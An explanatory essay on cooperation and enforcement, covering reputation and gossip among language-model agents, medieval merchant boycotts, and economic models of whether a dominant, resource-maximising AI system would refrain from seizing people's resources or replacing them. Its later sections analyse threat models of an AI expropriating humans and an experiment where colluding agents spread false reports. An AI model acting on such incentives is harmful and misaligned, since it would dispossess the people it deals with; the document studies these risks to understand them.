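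Under contagion, a single agent that always defects is enough to destroy cooperation among patient traders, so smaller groups do better. If one agent in 100 always defects, a group of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no such agent, while a group of 1,000 has a chance of only about 0.004 percent. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the best group size is on the order of 1/ε, where ε is the share of agents that always defect, so around 100 in this example. AI agents might therefore have reason to deal within small, closed groups even without any problem of distance or impatience, although they would give up some gains from trade.

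Traders who know each other's names can punish cheats individually, but if they learn only from their own deals, each finds out about one partner per round, so knowledge about who cheats accumulates slowly. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is then impossible if the number of traders, N, is so large that √N is much greater than 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly how many rounds ahead a trader cares about. If traders compare blacklists before each deal, the logarithm of N replaces √N in this condition. For a million traders, √N is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14. These are results about limits, so the figures indicate only the scale of the difference. Agents that can exchange long lists in milliseconds are well placed to benefit, provided that the lists are accurate.

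### Why communities are better at policing small deals

A deal can fail even when both sides act in good faith, for example because a tool crashes or a supplier runs out of stock, and outsiders may mistake this for a breach. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, modelled this problem in a large community. A deal succeeds with probability p if both traders cooperate and always fails if either defects. Future partners can see a trader's record of successes and failures, but not who was to blame. In the best strategies, partners punish a failure only some of the time.

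The results depend on g, the extra gain from cheating a cooperating partner divided by what joint cooperation adds over joint defection. In the usual notation, g = (T − R) / (R − P). Fudenberg and Wolitzky assume that two partners never settle on defection when cooperation is also an equilibrium between them and would leave both better off. Cooperation then requires g < 1 and p ≥ 4g / (1 + g)². With the standard payoffs, g = 1, so any noise rules out cooperation.

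If one good-faith deal in nine fails (p = 8/9), the paper's formula implies that very patient traders can get up to 97 percent of the payoff from full cooperation when g is 0.1. This falls to 81 percent at g = 0.4 and 56 percent at g = 0.5. When g is above 0.5, cooperation collapses.

Fixed pairs also suffer from noise and temptation, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that they suffer less than communities do. When a fixed pair stops cooperating after an accident, only those two lose. In a community, the trader who gets the blame then defects against others, who may get bad records too. Community enforcement is therefore relatively good at protecting small deals, while a long relationship with one partner is better for large ones. For AI agents, this suggests relying on reputation for small deals, such as buying some data, but not for large ones, such as access to a company's bank account.

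In the five-partner example, a boycott could deter a larger gain, ten times the value of a round's trade, because nobody made mistakes and everyone could identify the cheat. Better evidence of fault could therefore allow a community to protect larger deals than the model implies. For example, if an agent can prove from its logs that it delivered on time, a failed deal need not count against it.

### New names and new partners

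A boycott also fails if the cheater can come back under another name and the community treats newcomers as well as established members. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that communities can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a reputation.

In the five-partner example, suppose that A takes a new name after cheating and that partners put newcomers on probation, giving them nothing for the first n rounds. A then loses 5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ). It loses 9.8 over three rounds, slightly less than the 10 it gained by cheating, and 11.8 over four, so four rounds are enough to deter cheating. But honest newcomers must wait the same four rounds, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. If identities were hard to replace, the community could drop the probation.

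The same calculation applies if A keeps its name but finds five new partners who haven't heard of the breach or don't care. If A can replace its old partners within three rounds, it gains by cheating even though all of them have left. Rapid growth in the number of AI agents could therefore weaken community enforcement, since there would always be new partners who don't know who has cheated. However, having some bad agents among the strangers can discourage cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 1996 model by Ghosh and Ray in which traders hesitate to cheat a reliable partner because the replacement might cheat them.

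### Experiments with people

In theory, strangers can cooperate, but experiments suggest that people often don't. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, had students play the prisoner's dilemma for 30, 20, 10 or 0 cents, ten times the standard payoffs. After each round there was a 90 percent chance of another. In some sessions, players kept the same partner throughout a game. In others, the computer drew a new, anonymous partner every round. The table shows how often the players cooperated.

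| | First half of session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, 14 players | 46% | 63% |
| New partner each round, 14 players | 11% | 5% |
| New partner, last action shown, 14 players | 20% | 14% |
| Same partner, 6 players | 40% | 63% |
| New partner each round, 6 players | 18% | 12% |

With these payoffs, contagion could have sustained full cooperation in any group of up to 30, so impatience was not the obstacle. Groups of six did not cooperate significantly more than groups of 14, even though a defection would come back to the defector much sooner in the smaller groups. Telling players what their new partner had done in the previous round didn't make a significant difference either. That information covered only one round and did not show whether the partner had defected against an honest player or a cheat.

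Many players would have cooperated if they had expected others to. In three further sessions, between half and four-fifths of the players said before a one-shot game that they would cooperate if enough of the other 13 did. On average, these players needed eight others to cooperate. Players' expectations also responded quickly to the rules. Cooperation collapsed immediately when Duffy and Ochs switched a cooperative group from fixed partners to random ones, and it rose just as quickly when they switched from random partners to fixed ones.

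Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, tested the role of expectations by replacing some players with robots that followed the contagion strategy. The human players, who knew how many robots there were, cooperated most when all the others were robots and significantly less as the number of humans rose. Cooperation with the robots also increased when each round's game involved more members of the same fixed population, since a defection then spread faster. People evidently can respond to the threat of contagion, but they don't trust other people to carry it out. AI agents might have an advantage if they could credibly show one another which strategy they follow.

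Duffy and Xie report that Camera and Casari found in 2009 that people also cooperated significantly more when they could monitor one another's choices. The modest effect in the Duffy and Ochs sessions may therefore be due more to how little the players learned than to a general weakness of reputation.

### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* gives the most direct evidence on community enforcement among language-model agents. Agents in its helping game never met the same partner twice, so a recipient could not return the favour. Without gossip, agents built on six of the eight models never helped, while those built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8 percent of the time and those built on GPT-4o mini 36 percent.

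The researchers then let each recipient broadcast a comment on how the other agent had behaved, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation rose to between 60 and 100 percent, depending on the model. In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation here if δ is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient, so an act that costs 1 and is worth 3 needs a δ of only 1/3. It is also an equilibrium for every agent to defect, so the agents could have ignored the gossip. When the game had a known last round, most reasoning models kept defecting despite the gossip, as backward induction predicts.

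When the researchers added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents defected constantly, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, they still ended up worse off than the honest agents, who compared the reports with their own experience. A real marketplace could be harder to protect, because messages might not reach everyone as they did in the experiment, and an attacker might control thousands of accounts instead of two.

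How agents share information also seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the written comments with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good, and several models still did worse when they knew. This may partly explain why another experiment, *CoopEval* (2026), found reputation significantly less effective than repeated dealing with the same partner. In the gossip experiment's written comments, agents described what another agent had done and judged whether it was acceptable, so readers did not have to work out from a list of past moves who had cheated and who had punished a cheat.

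## How weaker traders can hold a stronger one to its word

Community enforcement is easiest to picture among traders of similar strength, but medieval merchants in foreign cities dealt with rulers much stronger than they were. A ruler could promise merchants safety, wait until they had unloaded their goods, and then take the goods or let a local mob take them. The merchants could rarely retaliate by force, because they were far from home and fortifications favoured the defender. King Edward I of England admitted in 1283 that, for lack of protection, "many merchants are put off from coming to this land".

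Long-distance trade in Europe grew rapidly between the eleventh and fourteenth centuries. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) explained part of this growth with a repeated game in which merchants can retaliate only by staying away. People dealing with a dominant AI system might be in a similar position, but this is an inference from a model of medieval trade.

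### Why losing one trader doesn't deter the ruler

In each round of the game, merchants decide whether to visit the city. The ruler taxes their trade and decides whom to protect, and he can rob some merchants while treating the others well.

Suppose x traders create a total value of x(20 − x) per round. Each additional trader adds less than the one before, and the total peaks at 100 with ten traders, which is the efficient level of trade. The ruler takes half, so he earns 50 per round and each trader earns 5. He can also seize one trader's goods for an extra 5. His discount factor is again 0.8, so an income of 1 in every later round is worth 4 today.

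If only the victim stays away afterwards, the remaining nine traders create 9 × 11 = 99. The ruler's income drops from 50 to 49.5, and losing 0.5 in every later round costs him 2. He gained 5 from the robbery, so he still comes out ahead by 3.

The victim's threat is weak because the last trader adds almost nothing at the efficient level. In this example, the threat would still deter a very patient ruler, with a δ of at least 0.91. In the original model, each trader is a vanishingly small part of the total, so the last one adds exactly nothing and the threat would not deter any ruler, however patient.

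The other nine traders are now safe, because robbing one of them would gain the ruler 5 but lose him 6 in later income. Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, points out the paradox that a ruler who abuses some merchants makes the rest more valuable to him and therefore more secure. Those who are still welcome have little reason of their own to give up their trade for the victim's sake.

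This result depends on how the ruler gains from cheating. In the original model, he saves the cost of protecting the merchants he neglects. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (Harbord and von der Fehr, 2011) shows that under some other plausible assumptions about those costs, individual retaliation works as well as a boycott. But it agrees that individual retaliation fails if the ruler profits by seizing goods, as he does in this example.

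### How large a boycott has to be

If m of the ten traders leave for good, the total value falls to 100 − m², so the ruler loses m²/2 per round, or 2m² altogether. The table compares this loss with what he gains by robbing that many traders.

| Traders who leave | Later income the ruler loses | Gain from robbing that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
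| 10 | 200 | 50 |

If all ten traders would leave after any robbery, the ruler would lose 200 by robbing anyone, so he has no reason to rob one trader for 5, or even all ten for 50.

A smaller group can also protect itself. If three of the traders come from the same town and always leave together, robbing all three gains the ruler 15 and costs him 18. A town with only two traders can't protect itself this way, because robbing both gains him 10 and costs him 8. Greif uses this kind of reasoning to explain why merchants organised differently in different places. The large Italian cities each sent enough merchants to matter to a foreign ruler. Most German towns were too small, so their merchants were easy to mistreat until the towns combined in the Hansa, a trading alliance that eventually included up to 200 towns.

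Word of mouth is a poor substitute for organisation when the traders are small and numerous. Suppose that 1,000 traders, each a hundredth of the size, bring the same total trade. Robbing one of them gains the ruler 0.05. If the victim tells nine friends and all ten stay away, the ruler loses only 0.02. It would take 16 traders staying away to deter him, and with 100,000 still smaller traders it would take 159. Greif and his co-authors prove more generally that if the number of merchants who hear of a robbery is at most a fixed multiple of the number of victims, retaliation can't protect the efficient level of trade.

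### The temptation to return

Suppose everyone has been told and all ten traders stay away. The first to come back has the city to itself and creates a value of 1 × 19 = 19. Even if the ruler still takes half, this trader earns 9.5 per round, nearly twice the usual 5.

The ruler can offer still better terms. As long as his share is worth at least 1.25 per round, he has no reason to rob his only trader, because losing that income would cost him 5. He can therefore credibly offer to take 7 percent, which leaves the trader with more than 17 of the 19.

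Others have reason to follow. Up to nine traders can return under separate deals without fear of robbery, because with nine or fewer in the city, the ruler loses more than 5 by driving one away. Once nine are back, he earns 49.5 per round again. If he foresees this, the threat of a boycott deters him little more than the threat of losing one trader.

In theory, a boycott could hold even if no one enforced it. If merchants expect the ruler to rob anyone who trades during the boycott, they stay at home. If he expects them to stay at home whatever he does, he might as well rob anyone who turns up. These expectations form an equilibrium. Greif and his co-authors find it implausible, because a ruler desperate for trade would surely welcome a merchant who came back.

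### Discipline or compensation

Greif and colleagues therefore concluded that the merchants needed an organisation with power over its members. Merchant guilds, associations that merchants formed in their home towns or abroad, seemed to fit. Many controlled trade at home, and a member who broke a boycott could lose the right to trade there. In the example, that right would have to be worth more than the 9.5 per round that the trader could earn by breaking the boycott. If the ruler cut the tax, the trader could earn more, so the right would have to be worth more too.

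Some evidence suggests that guilds took boycott-breaking seriously. During Genoa's boycott of Tabriz in the 1340s, the Genoese merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest way home, through Tabriz. His father had to defend him before Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Tommaso because he had been carrying no merchandise. When the German towns cut off food exports to Norway in 1284, they stationed ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns shut its merchants out of their trading offices abroad.

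Greif treats Bremen's expulsion as a milestone that helps explain why a German boycott of Bruges succeeded in 1307–1309. *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) argues that the same episode shows expulsion was a weak threat. Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years before they applied to rejoin. The Hansa never again expelled a town for refusing to join a boycott, and in 1388 it chose not to expel the Prussian towns when they stayed out of one against Flanders.

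In their view, the guilds demanded compensation, so they didn't need to discipline anyone. A boycott ended once the ruler paid the victims for their losses, and this changed how he would treat a merchant who broke the boycott.

Suppose the ruler has robbed one trader of 5, and the guild will resume trade next round if he pays 6.25. At a δ of 0.8, that payment exactly cancels his gain. If one trader now breaks the boycott and the ruler deals with it honestly forever, he earns 9.5 per round, for a total value of 47.5. If he robs this trader too, he gets 14.5 at once, pays the compensation next round and has all ten traders back, for a total value of 209.5. The guild doesn't defend boycott-breakers, so he faces no further penalty for robbing one. The trader can foresee this and stays at home.

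The argument is weaker if many traders break the boycott together. Even if the compensation is high enough to deter the ruler from robbing all ten traders, he would rather rob up to seven boycott-breakers and settle with the guild. But trading with eight or nine would bring him nearly as much as trading with all ten, so he would do better to keep his promises to them and ignore the guild.

The records confirm that rulers paid. Von der Fehr and Harbord list ten payments from Bruges to German merchants between 1360 and 1498, ranging from 107 to 18,000 Flemish pounds. But a promise to pay for an old breach does little to protect traders if nothing deters the next one. Von der Fehr and Harbord also cite Tabriz as a success. Its ruler promised in 1344 to compensate the Genoese, who lifted their boycott and came back, but according to Greif, they were then robbed again and many of them were killed.

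Another problem with the compensation theory is that it implies rulers should have preyed on merchants who broke a boycott, when in fact they sometimes rewarded them. Flanders gave the Prussian towns special concessions in 1388. *Social Capital and Collusion* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2003) reports that after an earlier boycott, which began in 1358, the Flemish rulers rewarded merchants from Kampen and Nuremberg for having continued to trade. Both boycotts still ended with payments to the Germans. A simpler explanation, consistent with the table above, is that a boycott can work even if some merchants break it, as long as enough trade stays away.

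### Did guilds protect trade or share out its profits?

Dessí and Ogilvie doubt that guilds existed to restrain foreign rulers. Most were local associations whose members never traded far from home. They gave their own ruler money, cheap loans or military help in return for a monopoly over local trade. In this account, guilds and rulers colluded, which left everyone else worse off. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes how the German state of Württemberg closed a widow's village shop after a retailers' guild complained about her.

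They object to the boycott theory itself because a large trading centre usually had half a dozen or more rival foreign guilds. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137 because its ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. A guild could discipline its own members but not those of another guild.

Some of the merchants' protection also came from force. After the ruler of Ceuta in North Africa took Genoese merchants' goods in 1231, Genoa sent its fleet. Because these merchants had a navy to defend them, their experience is poor evidence of what a boycott alone could do against a dominant AI system.

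Greif and his co-authors had anticipated part of the objection. If foreign guilds served only to squeeze rulers, powerful rulers would have had little reason to encourage them, yet they did. In the model, a ruler can earn more by making himself easier to punish, because more traders can then safely come. Suppose that each trader's goods are worth 20 to the ruler instead of 5. If traders can retaliate only individually, five can safely come and he earns 37.5 per round. If they can organise a full boycott, ten can safely come and he earns 50, a third more.

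But rulers could also welcome guilds because they were easy to tax. In a later model, Dessí and Piccolo (2015, *Merchant Guilds, Taxation and Social Capital*) find that, compared with tax collectors, a guild could raise money for the ruler more cheaply and without making consumers worse off, though the merchants it shut out lost.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Greif accepts that the Hansa, once it was secure, used its power to crush competing traders. Boycotts sometimes forced a ruler to negotiate and pay. The evidence that they made trade safer overall is weaker, because their effect is hard to separate from that of navies, alliances and private bargains. For example, Genoa's trade with North Africa more than doubled after a security agreement in 1161, but the two governments were also political allies.

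### What would have to be true of an AI system

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a lasting stake in future trade can curb even an all-powerful AI's incentive to prey on humans. Applying the merchant model to such an AI is an inference, and it holds only if several features of medieval trade also apply.

The threat of a boycott would deter the system only if it gained enough from the trade. Suppose the ruler could earn 45 per round without any traders, for example by making the goods himself. A full boycott would then cost him only 5 per round, or 20 in total. That would still deter him from robbing one trader, but not from robbing all ten for 50. An AI system that needed people to make its chips or run its power plants would lose a lot from a boycott, but it would lose less as it learned to do this work itself.

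People would also have to be able to withhold what the system needs. The ruler could take the goods inside his walls, but he couldn't make merchants bring more the following year. If an AI system could seize the mines and factories and operate them, or force people to keep working, people could no longer withhold what it needs.

Keeping little within the stronger trader's reach may help even when it has no future trade to lose. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* also considers a very powerful system that gets only one chance to take what humans have. If the humans have little worth stealing, the system may gain more by trading with them on credit. This works only if the humans can also be trusted to repay.

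Visibility might be a harder condition to meet for AI than it was for the merchants. A full boycott costs the ruler 200, so even a 2.5 percent chance that the other traders find out would deter him from robbing one of them. But a merchant knows when someone has taken his goods, whereas an AI system's customers might not notice slightly worse advice or a misuse of their data, and if they did, they might not be able to prove a breach.

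In 1261, Flemish wool buyers from five towns agreed to boycott any English seller who cheated one of them with short weight or poor-quality wool and refused to make amends. They appointed a man in each town to judge complaints. Users of a powerful AI system might need something similar, such as a shared record of incidents and an agreed body to rule on them before anyone calls a boycott.

They would also all have to keep refusing to deal with the system, even though the first company or country to resume could expect unusually good terms, as the first trader to return to the city could. If the system wanted more trade than people were willing to risk, it might even help them organise, for the same reason that a ruler might welcome a guild.

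However, a dominant system might need only some of its trading partners. After most of its foreign merchants jointly boycotted it in 1280–1282, Bruges respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. An AI system could likewise keep its agreements with a few indispensable companies or governments and break its agreements with everyone else. The partners it treated well would have little reason to join a boycott on behalf of the rest.

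## A dominant AI system with rivals and without them

Medieval merchants could restrain a ruler only if enough of them acted together. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson, looks at how people could be protected without organising, because they can move away or stop producing what they expect to lose.

Thompson makes the pessimistic assumptions that the AI system puts no value on human welfare, tries to get as many resources as it can, and is very capable. In the main example, the system makes paperclips and needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or take. Thompson then weakens the people's position in stages. At first they can punish the system. Later they can only flee to a rival, then they have nowhere to go, and finally the system has a single chance to take what they have.

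### When people can still punish theft

If the system takes the zinc, people can recover it and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a limit on electricity. They lose something by doing this, so they do it only if they would lose more from the theft. Suppose they lose 3 by punishing the system. A theft that would leave them with a loss of 5 is worth punishing, and a system that foresees this will buy the zinc instead. If they would lose only 2 from the theft, it isn't worth punishing, so the system takes the zinc.

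Thompson compares such losses to the crime that societies put up with because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. But ten unpunished thefts of 2 would take 20 from people, far more than the 3 they would have lost by punishing the first one. People therefore have a reason to punish a small theft early, but only if they recognise that it's part of a series.

### When people can flee to a rival

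Suppose next that humans can no longer effectively punish AI systems, but several equally strong systems each control their own area. None is dominant, since the others could fight it, but each can take what it likes from the people in its area. Those people can move some of their production to a rival's area.

The economist Charles Tiebout described a peaceful version of this in 1956. Residents who dislike their town's taxes and services can move to another, which gives towns a reason to offer good terms. In Thompson's version, AI systems compete by stealing less.

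The local system gets G by taking everything now, M each round if it takes a limited amount, and L each round after people have left, where G > M > L. People stay as long as the system takes only M, but they leave for good if it ever takes everything.

The system's choice has the same form as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with G, M and L in place of T, R and P. Restraint is therefore at least as good as taking everything if

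δ ≥ (G − M) / (G − L).

With G = 10 and M = 6, the system gains 4 once by taking everything and then loses 6 − L in every later round.

| What is left each round (L) | Lowest δ at which the system shows restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.5 | 0.89 |
| 6 or more | none |

If L is 6 or more, the system loses nothing later by taking everything now, so it has no reason to hold back, however patient it is. Thompson rules this out by assuming that M is larger than L. Under this assumption, a patient enough system will always show restraint, so much of the paper's optimism depends on it.

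People also have to be able to leave. They can take their skills, money and data to a rival, but they can't take a zinc mine, and a system that can confiscate everything in its area may also be able to close its borders. The rival also has to take less from them. Thompson suggests it might, because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If the rivals collude and all take the same share, people gain nothing by moving.

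### When people have nowhere to go

In the third case, a single system dominates and there is no rival to flee to. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles down and robs the same people every year does better by taking only part of what they have. They then have a reason to keep producing, which leaves the bandit more to take the next year. Olson said such a ruler has an "encompassing interest", because the ruler's income depends on everything the population produces.

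Suppose that people produce less as the system takes a larger share:

| Share the system takes | Output per round | The system gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The system does best over time by taking 60 percent, which gives it 6 per round. It could take all 10 once, but people would then expect to lose everything and would produce only 2 in each later round. So G is 10, M is 6 and L is 2, and the system keeps to 60 percent if δ is at least 0.5.

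The inequality is the same with and without rivals. L is low with rivals because people have left, and without them because people see no point in producing much or because the theft destroyed their equipment. Without rivals, each person works less because the system would take the results, so nobody has to coordinate anything. A boycott would require coordination, because each trader would be tempted to return.

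Rivals change how much people keep. Suppose people would move away if the local system took more than 40 percent. The system then gets 5 per round, and people keep 7.5 instead of 4. But the system also gains more by breaking off the arrangement, since it could take all 12.5 at once. If L is still 2, the required δ is 7.5 / 10.5, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 without rivals. Competition therefore gets people better terms but makes a moderately impatient system more likely to take everything.

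Thompson assumes that output never recovers after a total confiscation. In practice, people have to eat and might return to normal work fairly soon, but low output doesn't have to last long to deter the system. In the example without rivals, the system gains 4 by taking everything and loses 4 in each round of low output that follows. Discounted at δ = 0.8, the loss is 3.2 for one such round and 5.8 for two, so two rounds are enough.

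### Restraint without honest dealing

In the second and third cases, the system never trades, because Thompson assumes that even L, the little it can still take after people have fled or given up, is worth more to it than buying zinc at the market price. The model predicts that a strong system will limit what it takes, but not that it will keep its agreements. The system could break every contract it signed and still fit the model, as long as people kept producing. Thompson accepts that the argument also covers slavery. A patient slave-owner would feed and educate its slaves and give them medical care if this raised their output.

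A dominant system might still have reason to make promises. People who expect to lose everything produce 2 per round, while those who expect to lose 60 percent produce 10, so the system gains if they believe it will take no more than 60 percent. Thompson suggests that it could bind itself with a fixed tax schedule or a rule of due process before it takes property. But if nobody can enforce the limit, the system will keep to it only when δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as without a promise. With the promise, people know what to expect and can spot a breach more easily, but the system loses nothing extra by breaking it.

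Thompson expects a dominant AI system to be very patient, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. The June 2026 version of the paper also warns against training AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose so that the systems have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson argues that if a system trained this way became powerful anyway, it would be more likely to take everything at once.

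But the discount factor δ also depends on whether the system expects to stay in control. An ageless system that expects a rival to displace it next year has little reason to preserve next year's output.

### When the system has only one chance

In the fourth case, the system has only one chance to take what people have. Thompson's example is many superhuman systems, none of which has a secure claim to the people's zinc. A few stable rivals give people alternatives, but having many insecure systems can make things worse, because each may take what it can before another does.

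Thompson's solution comes from *Trading with Bandits*, a 2007 article by the economist Peter Leeson about late precolonial west central Africa. Armed middlemen there could rob the producers they traded with. The producers kept little worth stealing and traded on credit, with the middlemen paying first and collecting the goods later.

In the AI version, people decide how much zinc to produce before the system acts. The system takes any large stock they build up, but if they produce only what they need, there is hardly anything to take. The system can then either ignore them and use its time elsewhere, which is worth I, or pay now for zinc worth E that people will deliver later. If it gives that later delivery a weight of β, it pays in advance as long as βE is at least I. With E = 4 and I = 3, β has to be at least 0.75.

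This is the only case without effective punishment in which people get paid. It works because the system pays first, so it never has to keep a promise, and it can seize what little people have if they fail to deliver. The payment also has to be something the system can't take back, such as medical treatment or electricity that people have already used.

Thompson considers people worse off here than under a system that taxes them, even though this system pays for what it gets. That ranking makes sense if people suffer from having little worth stealing. A society that can't safely keep stocks or expensive machinery would probably be poor, and if the system isn't patient enough to pay in advance, people have only what they make for themselves.

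### Comparative advantage

In each case without punishment, people's safety depends on whether they produce something that the system can't get with fewer resources in another way. Thompson thinks they probably would, even if the system were better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who could wind yarn onto bobbins faster than the apprentice but leaves the winding to the apprentice, because the master's time is worth more at the loom. Thompson argues that a superintelligence might similarly have better uses for its computing time than mining zinc, such as designing nanomachines, and would leave the zinc to people.

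In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) accepts Ricardo's principle but denies that it protects people. In his example, two countries each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both save time even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

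The example assumes that Sylvania's workers survive and keep the resources they live on. If Freedonia could instead seize the land and energy that support Sylvania's 45 hours of work, and use them for 45 hours of work by its own, faster workers, it could make 75 hotdogs, whereas trading saved it one hour.

Yudkowsky points out that horses lost their jobs when cars arrived because their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. He then imagines a superintelligence that could capture all the Sun's energy. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of that energy, which he compares to someone with $170 billion giving away $77. Being able to afford the $77 isn't a reason to give it away. To earn it, people would have to sell something the buyer couldn't get for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could use that sunlight to make more of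 what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could make itself.

A reply to Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same point about food and energy. If AI can do all human work for less than it costs to keep a person alive and productive, an owner of those resources gets more by using them to run AI. The argument holds only if AI, including the robots for physical work, becomes that cheap.

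In terms of Thompson's model, the objection is that L could be high. After taking everything, the system would have people's land, power plants and machines as well as their zinc. If it could earn 8 per round by running these itself, L would be 8, more than the 6 it gets from restraint.

Greater patience would then make the system more dangerous. Suppose replacing people lowers its payoff by 20 once, because it has to build robots and overcome resistance, but raises its payoff by 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.8 these gains are worth 12, so the system leaves people alone. At δ = 0.95 they are worth 42, so it replaces them. Thompson's warning about short-sighted AI therefore applies only while the system gains more from keeping people than it would from having their resources without them.

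Rivals wouldn't help much either. A rival has little reason to compete for refugees whose work it doesn't need, and it may have as much use for their land as the first system does. Thompson stresses that the worst outcome requires punishment, exit and patience all to fail at once. That seems unlikely if the failures are independent, but cheap enough AI labour could make exit and patience fail together. It would also weaken the protection in the fourth case, because a threat to stop producing has little force against a system that can produce the same things itself.

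The effort needed to seize people's resources gives an AI system a reason to leave them alone. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) argued that a superintelligence would also have to consider what else it could do with the effort needed to capture Earth's sunlight. In the example, a one-off payoff loss of 50 from seizing the resources would deter the system even at δ = 0.95. This protection could be temporary, since the loss would probably shrink as the system became more capable.

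### What economists expect human work to be worth

Economists disagree about how valuable human work will be once AI can do all of it. Most of their models assume that people keep their property and that courts enforce contracts, so they give a fairly favourable picture of what people could offer a dominant system.

Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that if AI is scarce, its owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people. Smith later explained that this depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on how much land and energy data centres may use. A shortage of chips would also constrain a dominant system, at least until it had built more, but legal restrictions on data centres wouldn't, since nobody could enforce them against it.

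Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy. In his model, AI eventually does all the work essential for growth, and a person's work is worth at most the computing power needed to replace it. If replacing a worker takes 100 units of computing power and each unit produces 0.5 units of output, the worker can earn at most 50 units. That limit stays the same even if the economy grows a thousandfold, so workers' share of income approaches zero.

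Restrepo also shows that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they earned less, the economy could produce more by letting a few workers withdraw to a zone without AI and work as they used to. This proof fails if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of both, and partly because people own the land and would collect higher rents. The second reason assumes that people would keep their land, but the worry about a dominant system is that it would take the land from them.

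The system can still have a reason for restraint when people produce only a small share of its income. If people yield 6 per round and their resources would yield 5 without them, a patient system keeps them whether its total income is 10 or 10 billion. But Restrepo's result weakens people's threat to withhold work. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, whereas nobody would miss them in the economy he describes.

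Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) is more pessimistic because it includes land, which investment can't increase. In its model, output is proportional to LᵃKᵇWᶜ, where L is now labour (human and AI), K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add to 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of n⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages in half. In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below what a person needs to survive, because the workforce would shrink. When AI can do the same work, wages can fall as far as the cost of running the AI, which may be much lower.

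Better technology pushes wages up, and Epoch AI expects this to outweigh the shortage of land for some time, perhaps for many years after AI can do all work. It puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People could still live well on dividends or welfare payments, but those also depend on somebody enforcing their claims.

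Trade could also stop without any theft. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models how money circulates among people and AI agents that buy from one another. It finds that in equilibrium, weaker agents don't buy services from much more powerful ones, because their decision depends on where the money ends up as well as on the benefit of a single purchase. The powerful agents therefore bring the weaker ones no economic benefit. If this is right, a dominant system and humanity might have little trade to lose.

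Thompson considers a system that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might then pay it to stop, an idea that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. The larger the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would have to find something that a self-sufficient system wants and can't take.

### How soon AI could do without people

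For now, L is probably low, because AI depends on a great deal of human work. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for when this would change: a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. These systems would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories, and repair whatever broke. Cotra thought AI could plausibly reach this milestone within five to ten years.

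In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee thought there was less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

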